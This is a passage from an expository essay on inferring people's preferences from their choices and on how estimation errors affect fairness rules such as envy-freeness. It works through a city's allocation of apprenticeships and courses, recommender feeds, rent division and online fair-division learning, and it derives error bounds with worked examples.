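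Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first two steps for programming languages in which these small changes are easy to write. They support the third with evidence that judgements about rationality vary between cultures, between individuals, and within one person over time. They also note that a full account would need a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The third step is plausible for human behaviour as a whole, but it is a conjecture.

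The third step applies less clearly to one applicant's choices between courses and draws, because a sensible explanation of them may be quite short. The city also knows her ranking, which rules out the absurd explanations. But the ranking doesn't help the city tell whether she misjudges her chances, which it still needs to know. The explanations in which she misjudges them are only slightly more complicated than the one in which she judges them correctly, and they change v by 0.25.

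### Adding assumptions and questions

Armstrong and Mindermann think inferring preferences may still be possible. People judge what others want all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and recommend building them into the inference method.

Evans and colleagues' model allows for false beliefs and impatience, but not for every kind of irrationality. For example, a person who takes a long detour to a vegetarian café may be avoiding temptation, or he may have set out for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. The model assigns probabilities to such explanations instead of choosing one. Its conclusions depend on which explanations the researchers included, but other people can see and criticise these assumptions.

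The assumptions will never be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a slightly wrong model of behaviour leads to slightly wrong preferences or to very wrong ones. They cite experiments in which a wrong model caused large errors and a more realistic one reduced them. It would make sense for the city to try several plausible models and see whether its verdict about envy changes. If one model assumes that an applicant judges her chances correctly, another assumes that she is 25 points out, and she envies her neighbour under both, the city does not need to know which model is right.

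Observing choices in more environments does not solve this problem on its own. The applicant's move from repeated applications to the course narrowed the range for v only because the city assumed that she knew the success rates and planned well. Someone who became discouraged too easily might have made the same move with a much lower v.

Asking people about their reasoning can provide a different kind of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and think he is unlikely to have a better hand. Or she may want him to win because she is attracted to him, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. Her call fits both explanations, but knowing how she reasoned would show which is correct. The city could ask an applicant what she thought her chances were. It would have to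 assume that she understood the question and answered honestly, but this is easier to defend than assuming that everyone believes the published odds.

### Choices made for someone else

Even if the city knew exactly what each applicant would choose and what she believed, it would still have to decide whether a fairness rule should use those choices.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen criticised the idea that choice and preference are the same in several papers. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says the smaller one, so the second tells him he has nothing to complain about.

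The first boy's choice would have been sincere, but he still envies the second. Sen explains such cases by distinguishing sympathy from commitment. Someone acts out of sympathy if another person's welfare affects her own, and out of commitment if she does something because she thinks it is right, even though she expects to be worse off. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of politeness, his choice does not show that he would have enjoyed it more.

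An applicant might turn down a 70% chance of an apprenticeship so that her younger cousin can have it, and take a course she values at only 0.3. The city would infer that v is at least 0.7. A defender of revealed preference could reply that she does prefer this result, since her preferences include what happens to her cousin. That is reasonable for predicting what she will do, but envy-freeness compares what she gets with what others get. The city therefore needs to know what the course itself is worth to her, or it will treat generous people as if they were content with less.

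### Options that are out of reach

Another applicant turns down an apprenticeship at a distant firm because there is no bus and she has no car. She takes a local course instead. If the city records this as a choice between an apprenticeship and a course, it will conclude that she prefers the course.

With transport, she would value the apprenticeship at 1 and the course at 0.5. Without it, she would value the apprenticeship at only 0.2, because she would have to walk for hours each day. She was right to choose the course, and the city is right that she would not want the apprenticeship as things stand. But suppose her neighbour has a car and gets a place at the same firm. Whether she envies him depends on whether the city describes his outcome as the place alone or as the place with transport. She prefers her course to the place alone, but she would prefer the place with transport to her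 course.

*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) contrasts revealed preferences with "considered" ones, which are the choices people would make with adequate information, better options and enough self-control. The applicant has plenty of information and self-control, but she lacks better options because she has no bus. Mistakes about what options people have can also badly damage the inference itself. Skalse and Abate cite a study by Freedman and colleagues in which such mistakes were sometimes catastrophic.

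This problem is easier to fix than most of the others. The city can ask why she declined, or offer her a travel pass and see whether she changes her mind. It cannot remove every constraint, since everyone has limited time and money, and some constraints are not its responsibility. But when it could cheaply remove a constraint, it should not treat a choice made under that constraint as evidence that an unequal allocation is fair.

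### Preferences adapted to deprivation

The applicant without a bus still wants the apprenticeship and would say so if the city asked. Some people, however, stop wanting what they cannot have. The social theorist Jon Elster discusses this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If only preferences count, the fox loses nothing when someone else gets the grapes. Elster objects that the fox dislikes the grapes only because he expected to go without them. A preference that someone formed because of an allocation seems a poor justification for that allocation.

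Elster does not apply this to every change of preference. Someone who tries an apprenticeship and hates it has learned something. Someone may also deliberately decide to value what she has. The fox's preference, by contrast, changes without his noticing. One sign of this is that the preference would reverse if the missing option became available.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for much of her life. Men could move on to better-paid work, but women could not, and Jayamma did not protest. Nussbaum argues that such acceptance does not prove an arrangement is fair, because people may never have learned to think of themselves as entitled to anything better.

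Asking people more questions may not help, because they can sincerely give the same answer again. Sen often cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, a year after the Bengal famine began. Almost half of the widowers but very few of the widows described their health as poor or indifferent, although widows were generally more deprived.

Critics argue that discounting adapted preferences is paternalistic. Officials could dismiss anything a poor applicant wants by saying that her circumstances made her want it, while taking richer people's preferences at face value. Everyone's preferences have causes, and learning to like what is available is often sensible. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes similarly worries that when disabled people say they are content to be disabled, others may dismiss this as adaptation only because they have already assumed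 that disability is bad.

Nussbaum argues that governments should guarantee people certain opportunities without forcing them to use them. A person with enough food may choose to fast, but she is in a very different position from someone who is starving. Critics can reply that someone still has to decide which opportunities to guarantee. Even so, making that decision is less intrusive than telling an individual that she does not know what she wants.

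The city could follow the same approach by letting all applicants spend a week in an apprenticeship and a week on a course before they choose. If an applicant still preferred the course, the city would have much less reason to doubt her preference. If she changed her mind, the city would learn this without replacing her v with a number of its own. A short trial would give her a better basis for judging both options, although it would not undo a lifetime of low expectations.

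### Clicks as a proxy for utility

Balcan and colleagues suggested click-through rates as a proxy for utility in advertising. A click is easy to record and shows that something attracted the person's attention, but she may later wish she had not clicked.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a website to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may love crisps, or she may be hoping someone will take the bowl away. The paper models a person as having one part that acts on impulse and another that thinks ahead, and it treats the second part's preferences as the person's real ones.

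The person scrolls through a series of items. After each one, there is a probability q that she still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item tempts her to look at the next one whether she wants to or not. While she is interested, each item is worth b to her on average. Each item also takes time that she could have spent on something else, worth 1. Her expected number of items and expected utility are then

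length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p), and

utility = (b − 1) / (1 − q) − p / (1 − p).

The first term in the length is the number of items she wants to see, and the second is the number she sees only because of temptation. The table shows examples with b = 1.5.

| Feed | q | p | Items she wants | Extra items | Total length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
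| More interesting | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| More tempting | 0.80 | 0.50 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Much more tempting | 0.80 | 0.71 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

If a user's sessions on a website lengthen from five items to six, the operator cannot tell whether the site has made her better or worse off. If the operator keeps making the site more tempting, her sessions get longer until her utility reaches zero, and then she stops visiting.

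The same confusion can hide envy. Suppose a website gives one visitor the more tempting feed and her neighbour the original one, and she would respond to each feed as shown in the table. She looks at six items in her own feed and would look at five in his, so a check based on engagement would detect no envy, even though her feed is worth 1.5 to her and his would be worth 2.5.

Someone may also spend longer on instructional videos without being tempted, because a series takes ten videos to explain what one could have. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement gives nearly the best result for the person if no content is very tempting and all of it has roughly equal value. These conditions may hold for some advertisements, but an exaggerated headline can attract many clicks to a bad offer. The model also concerns the length of a session, so it does not show how often a single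 click on an advertisement is misleading.

### Evidence from social media

The best evidence on how much engagement differs from what people want comes from social media. Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023 (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked each user whether they wanted to see tweets like these.

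Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. But people rated its tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the recent ones, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people wanted overall, and a misleading one for political tweets.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values expressed in posts, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, with people's own values. They recruited 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. Posts from accounts people followed tended to express values they shared, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm promoted correlated negatively with users' own (−0.15).

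People tended to like and repost posts that matched their values, with average correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the action and the person's party. For replies, the correlation was near zero (−0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans). People often reply because they disagree, yet X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. The correlations come from only 149 people over 24 hours, and the study does not show that replies caused the mismatch. People may also want to see posts that conflict with their values, as when someone who values kindness wants to read about cruelty.

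In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave young adults a minute to scroll through eight posts, then asked them to divide ten coins between similar posts according to what they would like in an ideal feed. The participants gave more coins to reliable sources but did not engage with them more. The study helps to show what such a gap looks like, but not how common it is, because the final sample had only 20 people and the researchers had deliberately excluded those whose behaviour matched their stated preferences.

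Regret is another sign that people's behaviour does not match their preferences. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 34,000 smartphone screenshots. People felt the most regret when they drifted away from what they had picked up their phones to do, which happened in about 60% of sessions.

A website could use surveys to find out when engagement is misleading. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking whether people are more satisfied after longer sessions, or asking how long they had wanted to stay. In the example with the more tempting feed, the visitor wanted to see five items and saw six, so the difference measures how much temptation affected her. Surveying a small sample of visitors could help the website decide how far to trust its much larger record of clicks.

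But stated preferences have problems too. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what people said they wanted, people saw less anger and hostility but also fewer tweets from their political opponents. *Compass* (2026) questions whether people can state their preferences on demand, since they may need time to think about their goals and how they want to spend their attention.

People may also change their behaviour to influence the algorithm, like applicants who turn down a course in the hope of a better offer. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) considers someone who wants calm music while working but listens for longer when a music service plays something else. To get calm music in future, she may have to avoid the other kind even when she would have enjoyed it.

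### How these errors affect different fairness rules

The city has one apprenticeship and one course for two similar applicants. The course is worth 0.3 to each, but the city may infer the wrong number for the first applicant. If she treats the odds the city announces as half what they are, it will infer 0.6. If she instead values the course at 0.8, but only because she has given up hope of anything better, the number is accurate but may be a bad guide to what is fair. And if she turned down an apprenticeship because there was no bus, the city may conclude that she prefers the course and perhaps value it at 1.2.

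The table shows her chance of getting the apprenticeship under each rule if the city fills both places and uses the correct number for the second applicant.

| Rule | Course at 0.3 | Course at 0.8 | Course at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual fairness, if the metric treats them as identical | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Envy-freeness or PIIF, with the same metric | 50% | 50% | Anything from 0% to 50% |
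| Equal utility | 50% | 22% | Impossible |
| Highest sum of utilities | Any chance | 0% | 0% |

Individual fairness protects her because it ignores preferences, though it would also stop the city from giving her a course she actually preferred. Envy-freeness and PIIF protect her here as long as the city gets her ranking right, because both applicants want the apprenticeship. Her ranking would not be enough if she were comparing a course with a neighbour's lottery, because the exact value of v would then matter. The sum of utilities is the most easily distorted. Maximizing it takes the apprenticeship away from her as soon as she seems to mind the course less than the other applicant does, even if that is because she has learned to expect less.

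## How errors in utility estimates affect a fairness rule

Even if the city avoids all these mistakes, it will rarely find an applicant's exact v. Her choices might show only that v lies between 0.4 and 0.7. Whether that range is narrow enough depends on the fairness rule, on what other people receive, and on how the city uses its estimates to pick an allocation.

### How much envy an error can hide

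Let u be an applicant's true utility function and û the city's estimate of it. The estimation error, ε, is the largest difference between u and û for any outcome. A lottery's expected utility is a weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, so its estimated and true expected utilities also differ by at most ε.

Suppose the city finds no envy when it uses its estimates. For an applicant i and any other person j, this means that û_i(π(i)) ≥ û_i(π(j)). Then

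u_i(π(i)) ≥ û_i(π(i)) − ε ≥ û_i(π(j)) − ε ≥ u_i(π(j)) − 2ε.

The middle step uses the city's finding, and the first and last steps each allow for an error of ε, so the applicant may still envy j, but by at most 2ε. The same reasoning works for PIIF if we replace π(j) with the alternative lottery p.

Envy reaches 2ε when the city overrates what someone has by ε and underrates what another person has by ε. Suppose an applicant values the original course at 0.5 and the bookkeeping course at 0.7, but the city puts both at 0.6, so ε is 0.1. The city expects her not to envy her neighbour if she takes the original course and he takes bookkeeping, but she envies him by 0.2. If the city had overrated both courses by 0.1, the errors would have cancelled out.

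The limit is lower if the two people's lotteries overlap, because errors matter only where the probabilities differ. If D is the total variation distance between the lotteries, the hidden envy is at most 2εD. When everyone gets the same lottery, D is 0 and no error can hide any envy. The limit also drops, to ε, if the city has to estimate only v because it has fixed the utility of the apprenticeship at 1 and the utility of no place at 0.

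In the running example, an applicant has a course and her neighbour has a 60% chance of an apprenticeship. If her v is between 0.4 and 0.7 and the city uses the midpoint, 0.55, then ε is 0.15. The city estimates that she envies him by 0.05, but she may envy him by as much as 0.2 or prefer her own course by as much as 0.1. As before, the probability that she envies him is two thirds if every v in the range is equally likely. To be 95% sure that she does not envy him, the city would have to cut his chance of an apprenticeship to 41.5%. Even this might not satisfy a strict rule that allows no envy. If 100 applicants were in her position and their values of v were independent, about five of them would still envy him, and the probability that none did would be less than 1%.

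### Equal utility and the worst-off person

Similar bounds hold for rules that compare different people's utilities. If the city's estimates show that i and j have equal utility, then

|u_i(π(i)) − u_j(π(j))| ≤ |u_i(π(i)) − û_i(π(i))| + |û_j(π(j)) − u_j(π(j))| ≤ 2ε.

For example, the city may give courses to two applicants because it estimates both their values at 0.6, when they are really 0.5 and 0.7. Each estimate is off by 0.1, but the true gap is 0.2. Because the gap depends on the errors for both people, it can reach 2ε even when v is the only unknown for each.

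For the worst-off rule, let W(π) be the lowest utility that anyone has under the policy π, and let Ŵ(π) be the city's estimate of it. If no single utility is wrong by more than ε, then the lowest one is not wrong by more than ε either. Suppose the city picks the policy π̂ with the highest Ŵ, but π* is really the best policy. Then

W(π̂) ≥ Ŵ(π̂) − ε ≥ Ŵ(π*) − ε ≥ W(π*) − 2ε.

The worst-off person therefore has at most 2ε less than the worst-off person would have under the best policy. Suppose two applicants value the course at 0.5 and 0.3, and the city estimates 0.4 for both. The city has one course and one apprenticeship and does not use lotteries. According to its estimates, who gets the course makes no difference. If the city gives the course to the applicant who values it at 0.3, the lowest utility is 0.3 instead of 0.5.

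When the city maximises the sum of utilities, the errors can add up across people. With n people, the city may lose up to 2nε of total utility, or an average of 2ε per person.

These bounds for equal utility, the worst-off person and the sum assume that the city has put people's utilities on the right scales. Even a perfect estimate of each v would not ensure that. The bound on envy does not depend on this assumption.

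### Why a small average error is not enough

To use these bounds, the city needs to know the largest error, but tests of a statistical model often give only an average. Suppose the average error for 100 applicants is 0.05. Every estimate may be off by 0.05, and then nobody has hidden envy of more than 0.1. Or 90 estimates may be perfect and ten off by 0.5. One of those ten applicants might value the course at 0.15 when the city's estimate is 0.65. If she gets a course and her neighbour gets a 60% chance of an apprenticeship, she envies him by 0.45, but the city detects no envy.

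An average does put some limit on large errors. If the average error is m, then at most a share m/t of people can have errors above t. Since nobody else can have hidden envy of more than 2t, a policy that is envy-free on the estimates satisfies the approximate form of envy-freeness with α = m/t and β = 2t. For an average error of 0.05, this gives:

| Envy of more than | Largest possible share of pairs |
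|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 20% |

To guarantee that at most 5% of pairs have envy of more than 0.1, the average error would have to be at most 0.0025. Real errors are probably less concentrated than in the worst case, but the city cannot tell from the average alone. It would learn more from the root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight. The root mean square error is 0.05 if every estimate is off by 0.05, but 0.16 if ten are off by 0.5.

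### How the choice of allocation selects errors

A small average error is even less reassuring when the city uses its estimates to decide who gets what. Suppose 100 applicants all have v = 0.5, and the city estimates 0.65 for half of them and 0.35 for the other half, so the errors average out to zero. It has ten courses to give out, along with some tickets that each carry a 60% chance of an apprenticeship. To avoid envy, it gives the courses to people whose estimated v is 0.65, but all ten envy the ticket holders by 0.1. If the city had chosen ten people at random, about five would have had estimates of 0.35, and it would have noticed envy.

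*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general effect. In its example, three options are each worth exactly 0, and the estimates of their values have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so anyone who picks the option that looks best should expect to be disappointed. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. A city choosing among applicants with similar tastes is therefore especially prone to this disappointment.

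As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods before comparing them, much as Chajewska and Koller used a prior to correct noisy answers. Moving an estimate of 0.65 halfway towards a mean of 0.5, as in the earlier example, gives 0.575. Since this is below 0.6, the city would now expect envy. The 2ε bound doesn't need this correction because it holds for every allocation, including the one the city picks.

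Saving money makes the problem worse. In the earlier advertising example, the website believes that a visitor values another visitor's advertisement, C, at 0.1, so it shows her B, which she values at 1, 10% of the time. This is the cheapest way to prevent envy according to the website's estimates. If she really values C at 0.15, she envies the other visitor by 0.05. The website could guard against an error of this size by showing B 15% of the time, but this would increase its expected loss by half.

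### Leaving a margin

The same problem affects people who share a flat. Critch (2015), in *Robust Rental Harmony*, complains that existing tools for dividing the rent tend to return prices "on the boundary of envy", where a tiny change in someone's preferences can create envy. Peters, Procaccia and Zhu (2022), in *Robust Rent Division*, show how this happens on Spliddit, a website that people have used to divide rent more than 30,000 times. In their example, three people share a flat that costs $1,000 a month:

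| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Alice | 300 | 400 | 300 |
| Value to Bob | 300 | 700 | 0 |
| Value to Charlie | 300 | 100 | 600 |
| Rent under Spliddit's rule | 100 | 500 | 400 |
| Rent under the robust rule | 200 | 450 | 350 |

Alice takes Room 1, Bob takes Room 2 and Charlie takes Room 3. Each person's utility is the value they place on their room minus its rent. Spliddit's rule picks the envy-free division with the highest minimum utility, which gives everyone 200. But Bob would also get 200 from Alice's room. If he moves in, finds a defect and decides his room is worth only 600, he will envy her by 100.

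The robust rule, called lexislack, maximizes the smallest margin by which anyone prefers their own room to another, then the second smallest, and so on. In this example everyone prefers their own room by at least 150, and Bob would still prefer his by 50 after finding the defect. Alice's utility falls from 200 to 100, while Bob's and Charlie's rise to 250.

Peters and colleagues prove that if the smallest margin is s, the division remains envy-free as long as no value is off by more than s/2. Equivalently, a city that knows its largest error is ε can avoid hidden envy by requiring a margin of 2ε on its estimates.

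Peters and colleagues also tried two rules that use simulated errors. One maximises the probability of envy-freeness, and the other minimises the expected envy. On 1,000 real cases from Spliddit, with random errors of up to 9% in each value, lexislack and both of these rules were much more robust than Spliddit's rule. Lexislack also did well on new errors, but the simulation-based rules did worse, apparently because their divisions were fitted too closely to the 100 simulated sets of errors used to choose them. Since the errors in these tests were not real users' errors, the results do not show how often people come to envy their flatmates.

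Adjusting the rent makes it easier to create a margin, but the city has no prices to adjust. A margin is impossible when two applicants have the same utility function, because if neither envies the other, both must value the two outcomes equally. The city can still protect these applicants by giving them the same lottery, since neither will then envy the other even if the utility estimates are wrong.

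The available margin also affects how much information the city needs. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Envy-Free Allocation of Indivisible Goods via Noisy Queries*, consider two people who are dividing m items. An algorithm can ask how much they value an item, but each answer contains a random error. Let Δ be the largest margin by which any allocation avoids envy. Unless Δ is very small, the number of questions needed to find an envy-free allocation is roughly proportional to

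m^2.5 / Δ².

Halving the margin therefore requires about four times as many questions, and the number grows without limit as the margin approaches zero. With a wide enough margin, the algorithm does not have to ask about every item and can allocate the rest at random.

A simpler analysis by Li and colleagues adds up the largest likely error for every item and arrives at m³/Δ² questions. The better result uses the fact that independent errors partly cancel. With 100 items and a typical error of 0.05 on each, the total error could be 5 if all the errors go the same way, but will typically be about 0.5 if they are independent. The city cannot count on this cancellation if its errors have a common cause, such as a wrong assumption about how an applicant judges her chances.

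### Errors from sampling people

So far, the city has had estimates for everyone affected. A website, however, also has to decide what to show people it has never seen. It can check for envy in a sample of visitors, but other visitors may still envy each other, even if the website knows the sampled visitors' utilities exactly. Balcan and colleagues study this sampling error. They take the sampled people's utilities as given, so their results don't cover estimation error.

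One way to treat a new visitor is to give her the same lottery as the most similar person in the sample. If that person's utility for any outcome differs from hers by at most β/2, using his utilities in place of hers is like making an estimation error of β/2, so she envies nobody by more than β. But the sample has to include someone similar to almost every possible visitor, and the number of people needed for this can grow exponentially with the number of characteristics that matter.

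Balcan and colleagues prove that no other way of extending the decisions avoids this problem in general. They describe a population with q characteristics and 4^q types of people, each with a favourite outcome picked by a coin toss. The sample contains half of the types, and everyone in it gets their favourite. The sample does not help predict what the remaining types want. If q is 5 or more, at least 4% of pairs will almost certainly involve substantial envy, however the website treats the remaining types. With ten characteristics, this happens even with a sample of 524,288 people.

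Real preferences are more predictable than coin tosses, but the result shows that a website needs to restrict the rules it considers. With a fixed list of N possible rules, it needs at least

ln(N/δ) / (2γ²)

randomly chosen pairs of people. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of all pairs with envy above β will then exceed the share in the sample by at most γ, whichever rule the website picks. For γ = δ = 0.05, this means 1,981 pairs for 1,000 rules and 3,363 pairs for a million. The guarantee covers every rule on the list, so choosing the one that does best in the sample does not undermine it.

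Most useful families contain infinitely many rules. One example is the family of rules that score each outcome with a weighted sum of features and pick the outcome with the highest score. Balcan and colleagues measure a family's flexibility by its Natarajan dimension. This is the largest number of people who can each be assigned two different outcomes so that, for every way of picking one of the two for each person, some rule in the family produces those picks. For scoring rules with q features, the dimension is at most q. In their main theorem, the website can randomise between a fixed number of rules from such a family, and the required sample grows roughly in proportion to the dimension, so doubling the number of features roughly doubles the sample.

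Under the theorem, a policy that satisfies tolerances α and β in the sample will, with high probability, satisfy α + 7γ and β + 4γ in the whole population. The website can reduce γ by sampling more people, but halving it takes about four times as many.

We can combine this with the 2ε bound. If the website finds no envy in its sample using estimates that are within ε of the truth, then in the whole population

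Pr[u_i(π(i)) < u_i(π(j)) − 2ε − 4γ] ≤ 7γ.

If ε is 0.15 and γ is 0.01, at most 7% of pairs involve envy of more than 0.34. A larger sample can lower the 0.34 threshold towards 0.30 but no further, because observing more people does not correct the errors in their estimated utilities. To reduce ε, the website needs more or better information about each person.

### Testing for envy directly

An auditor can avoid estimating a whole utility function by giving someone another person's outcome and observing the response. Do and colleagues designed such an audit for recommender systems, such as those that choose songs or films. The audit of a single user works as follows:

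1. At each step, the auditor shows the user either her normal recommendation or one that another user would have received in the same situation.
2. The auditor records her response as a number between 0 and 1, and keeps a confidence interval for her average response to each person's recommendations.
3. If another user's recommendations are clearly no more than a small tolerance better than her own, the auditor stops testing them.
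4. The audit reports envy if someone else's recommendations are clearly better than her own. If there are none left to test, it reports no envy beyond the tolerance.

The auditor also limits the harm to the user. If her average utility might fall below a chosen fraction of its normal level, the auditor returns to her usual recommendations for a while. Do and colleagues prove that, with a probability set in advance, the audit reaches a correct verdict and respects this limit throughout. When the limit is loose, the number of steps grows with the inverse square of the gap between her own recommendations and the others, so a gap half as large takes about four times as long to detect. The tolerance ensures that the audit ends even if the gap is zero.

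Comparing every user with every other would be impractical on a large website, so the full audit uses random samples. In their experiments, Do and colleagues compared each of 41 users with 75 others. If the audit finds no envy, the auditor can be 95% confident that at least 90% of all users each envy no more than 10% of the others by more than 0.05. These percentages determine the sample sizes, which do not grow with the number of users. The audit can still miss a user who envies fewer than 10% of the others.

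The experiments used film ratings from MovieLens and listening records from Last.fm, with about 2,000 users and 2,500 items each. Nobody knew how these users would have responded to every item, so Do and colleagues filled the gaps with a statistical model and treated the results as true preferences. They then simulated a recommender system that learned these preferences from 70% of the data.

In the recommender system, envy rose and then fell as the estimates improved. The simplest version described each user with a single number and recommended popular items to everyone, so nobody had anything to envy. Versions of intermediate complexity personalised their recommendations but misjudged some users, which created envy. Envy decreased again as the models became detailed enough to capture people's tastes. A city that replaces equal chances with a personalised system could also create envy if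 its estimates are only moderately good.

When the simulated system was envy-free, the audit made users slightly worse off while it ran, because it showed them recommendations they liked less. When the system was not envy-free, audited users who envied other users' recommendations were better off on average, because the audit gave them some of those recommendations. These results support the method as a statistical procedure. With real users, the auditor would have to rely on clicks or listening time, which temptation can distort.

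The audit also requires swapping people's outcomes easily and often. A music service can play one user another user's song, but the city cannot give an applicant her neighbour's apprenticeship for a few months and then take it away.

If the same people divide things repeatedly, they can instead report envy themselves. *Learning Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items from Limited Feedback* considers research groups that share laboratory time each week. In the main version, the algorithm receives only one complaint about each proposed allocation. It keeps the set of valuations that fit the complaints so far, much like the feasible set in the 2001 method, and proposes an allocation that would be fair under one of them. Each new complaint rules out that valuation and shrinks the set. If a bundle's value is the sum of its items' values, the number of rounds remains manageable as groups and items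 are added. But if the feedback reveals only that someone has a complaint, and not who envies whom, the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of groups.

### Learning while allocating

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2024), in *Honor Among Bandits*, ask whether a decision-maker can be fair from the start, while it is still learning what people want. In their main example, a food bank receives donations one at a time and must immediately send each one to a food pantry. It learns how much a pantry values a type of food only by sending that pantry some. The food bank wants to maximise the total value to the pantries, but no pantry should ever prefer another's chances of receiving the next donation.

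Their algorithm has two stages. For the first T^(2/3) of T donations, every pantry has an equal chance of getting each one, which is envy-free whatever the pantries want. The food bank then calculates a confidence interval for every value and, for the remaining donations, uses the best policy that would be envy-free for all the values in those intervals. With probability at least 1 − 1/T, there is no envy in expectation at any step.

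With a million donations, the first stage uses 10,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the remaining errors are about 1 in 100, because they shrink with the square root of the number of observations. Allowing for these errors adds a loss of about 0.01 per donation, or 10,000 in total. A shorter first stage would leave larger errors, and a longer one would waste more donations. The total loss therefore grows like T^(2/3), where T is the number of donations and the loss is measured against the best envy-free policy for someone who knew all the values.

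The difficult part of the proof is showing that caution makes the policy only slightly worse, since the best envy-free policy often has no margin. Procaccia and colleagues prove that there is always a policy almost as good in which every pair of pantries either has a margin or gets identical chances. Small errors cannot cause envy in either case.

They also prove that no algorithm can do much better. Suppose there are two pantries, A and B, and two types of food. Pantry A values the second type more than pantry B does, so the food bank would like to send all of it to A. Whether this causes envy depends on a tiny difference in how B values the two types. To detect this difference, the food bank has to send B about T^(2/3) donations that A valued more.

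Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Online Fair Division with Bandit Learning*, find that proportionality, a weaker rule than envy-freeness, is easier to learn. It requires only that each of n people gets at least 1/n of the total value they place on everything. If each person's values add up to 1, the loss under proportionality grows like √T, which is 1,000 for a million donations. For envy-freeness it still grows like T^(2/3). One reason may be that proportionality compares each person's share with a fixed standard, whereas envy-freeness compares it with every other person's share.

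These guarantees concern pantries' chances before each donation, so bad luck may still leave a pantry envying what another has received. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably keep this envy below about √T. The hidden constants in the guarantees can also be large. For envy-freeness, their proven bound on the loss grows exponentially with the number of pantries, although they expect the true figure to be much lower.

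A food bank can learn in this way because it supplies the same pantries repeatedly. The city gives most applicants one place, so it may have nothing left to give someone by the time it has seen how much she values a course.

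## Why estimates can be worse for some groups

The city may have much longer records for long-time residents than for newcomers, most of whom have applied once or never. The proposal assumes that the city can still estimate both groups' utilities equally well, and whether it can depends partly on what "equally well" means.

### What equal accuracy could mean

The city could compare groups on at least four measures:

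- The average error is the average difference between a person's estimated and true utility, ignoring its direction.
- The average overestimate is the same average with the direction included, so underestimates count as negative.
- Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs of outcomes that the estimates put in the right order.
- The rate of missed envy is the share of people who really envy someone but appear not to, among all who really envy someone.

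Suppose there are three groups of applicants, and everyone within a group has the same utilities. All of them get the original course, which has utility v for them, and compare it with a neighbour's 60% chance of an apprenticeship. The city also estimates w, their utility for the bookkeeping course.

| Group | True v, w | Estimated v, w | Average error | Average overestimate | Order of the two courses | Envy of the neighbour |
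|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 0.65, 0.50 | 0.55, 0.40 | 0.1 | −0.1 | Right | False alarm |
| Newcomers | 0.55, 0.50 | 0.65, 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Right | Missed |
| Commuters | 0.55, 0.50 | 0.45, 0.60 | 0.1 | 0 | Wrong | Found |

The average error is the same for all three groups, but the city fails to detect that every newcomer is envious. Its estimates for the commuters are not too high on average, yet theirs is the only group whose courses it ranks in the wrong order. If the neighbour's chance were 30%, nobody would envy him, so the city would miss no envy even though every estimate would be as wrong as before.

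Undetected envy can also be more common in one group than in another even when the rates of missed envy are equal. Suppose 10 out of 100 residents and 50 out of 100 newcomers envy someone, and the city misses half the cases in each group. Then 5% of residents and 25% of newcomers have envy that the city does not know about.

For envy-freeness and PIIF, the rate of missed envy matters most, because each missed case is a person the rule was supposed to protect. If all outcomes are certain, the city can reasonably use ranking accuracy instead, as long as it counts only comparisons between what a person has and what others have.

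Rules that compare people's utilities are more sensitive to the average overestimate. Suppose a resident and a newcomer both value the course at 0.6, but the city underestimates residents by 0.1 and overestimates newcomers by 0.1. To maximise total utility, the city gives the newcomer the course and the resident the apprenticeship, and does the same for every such pair. Swapping the two places would leave the true total unchanged, so an audit of total utility would not reveal the bias.

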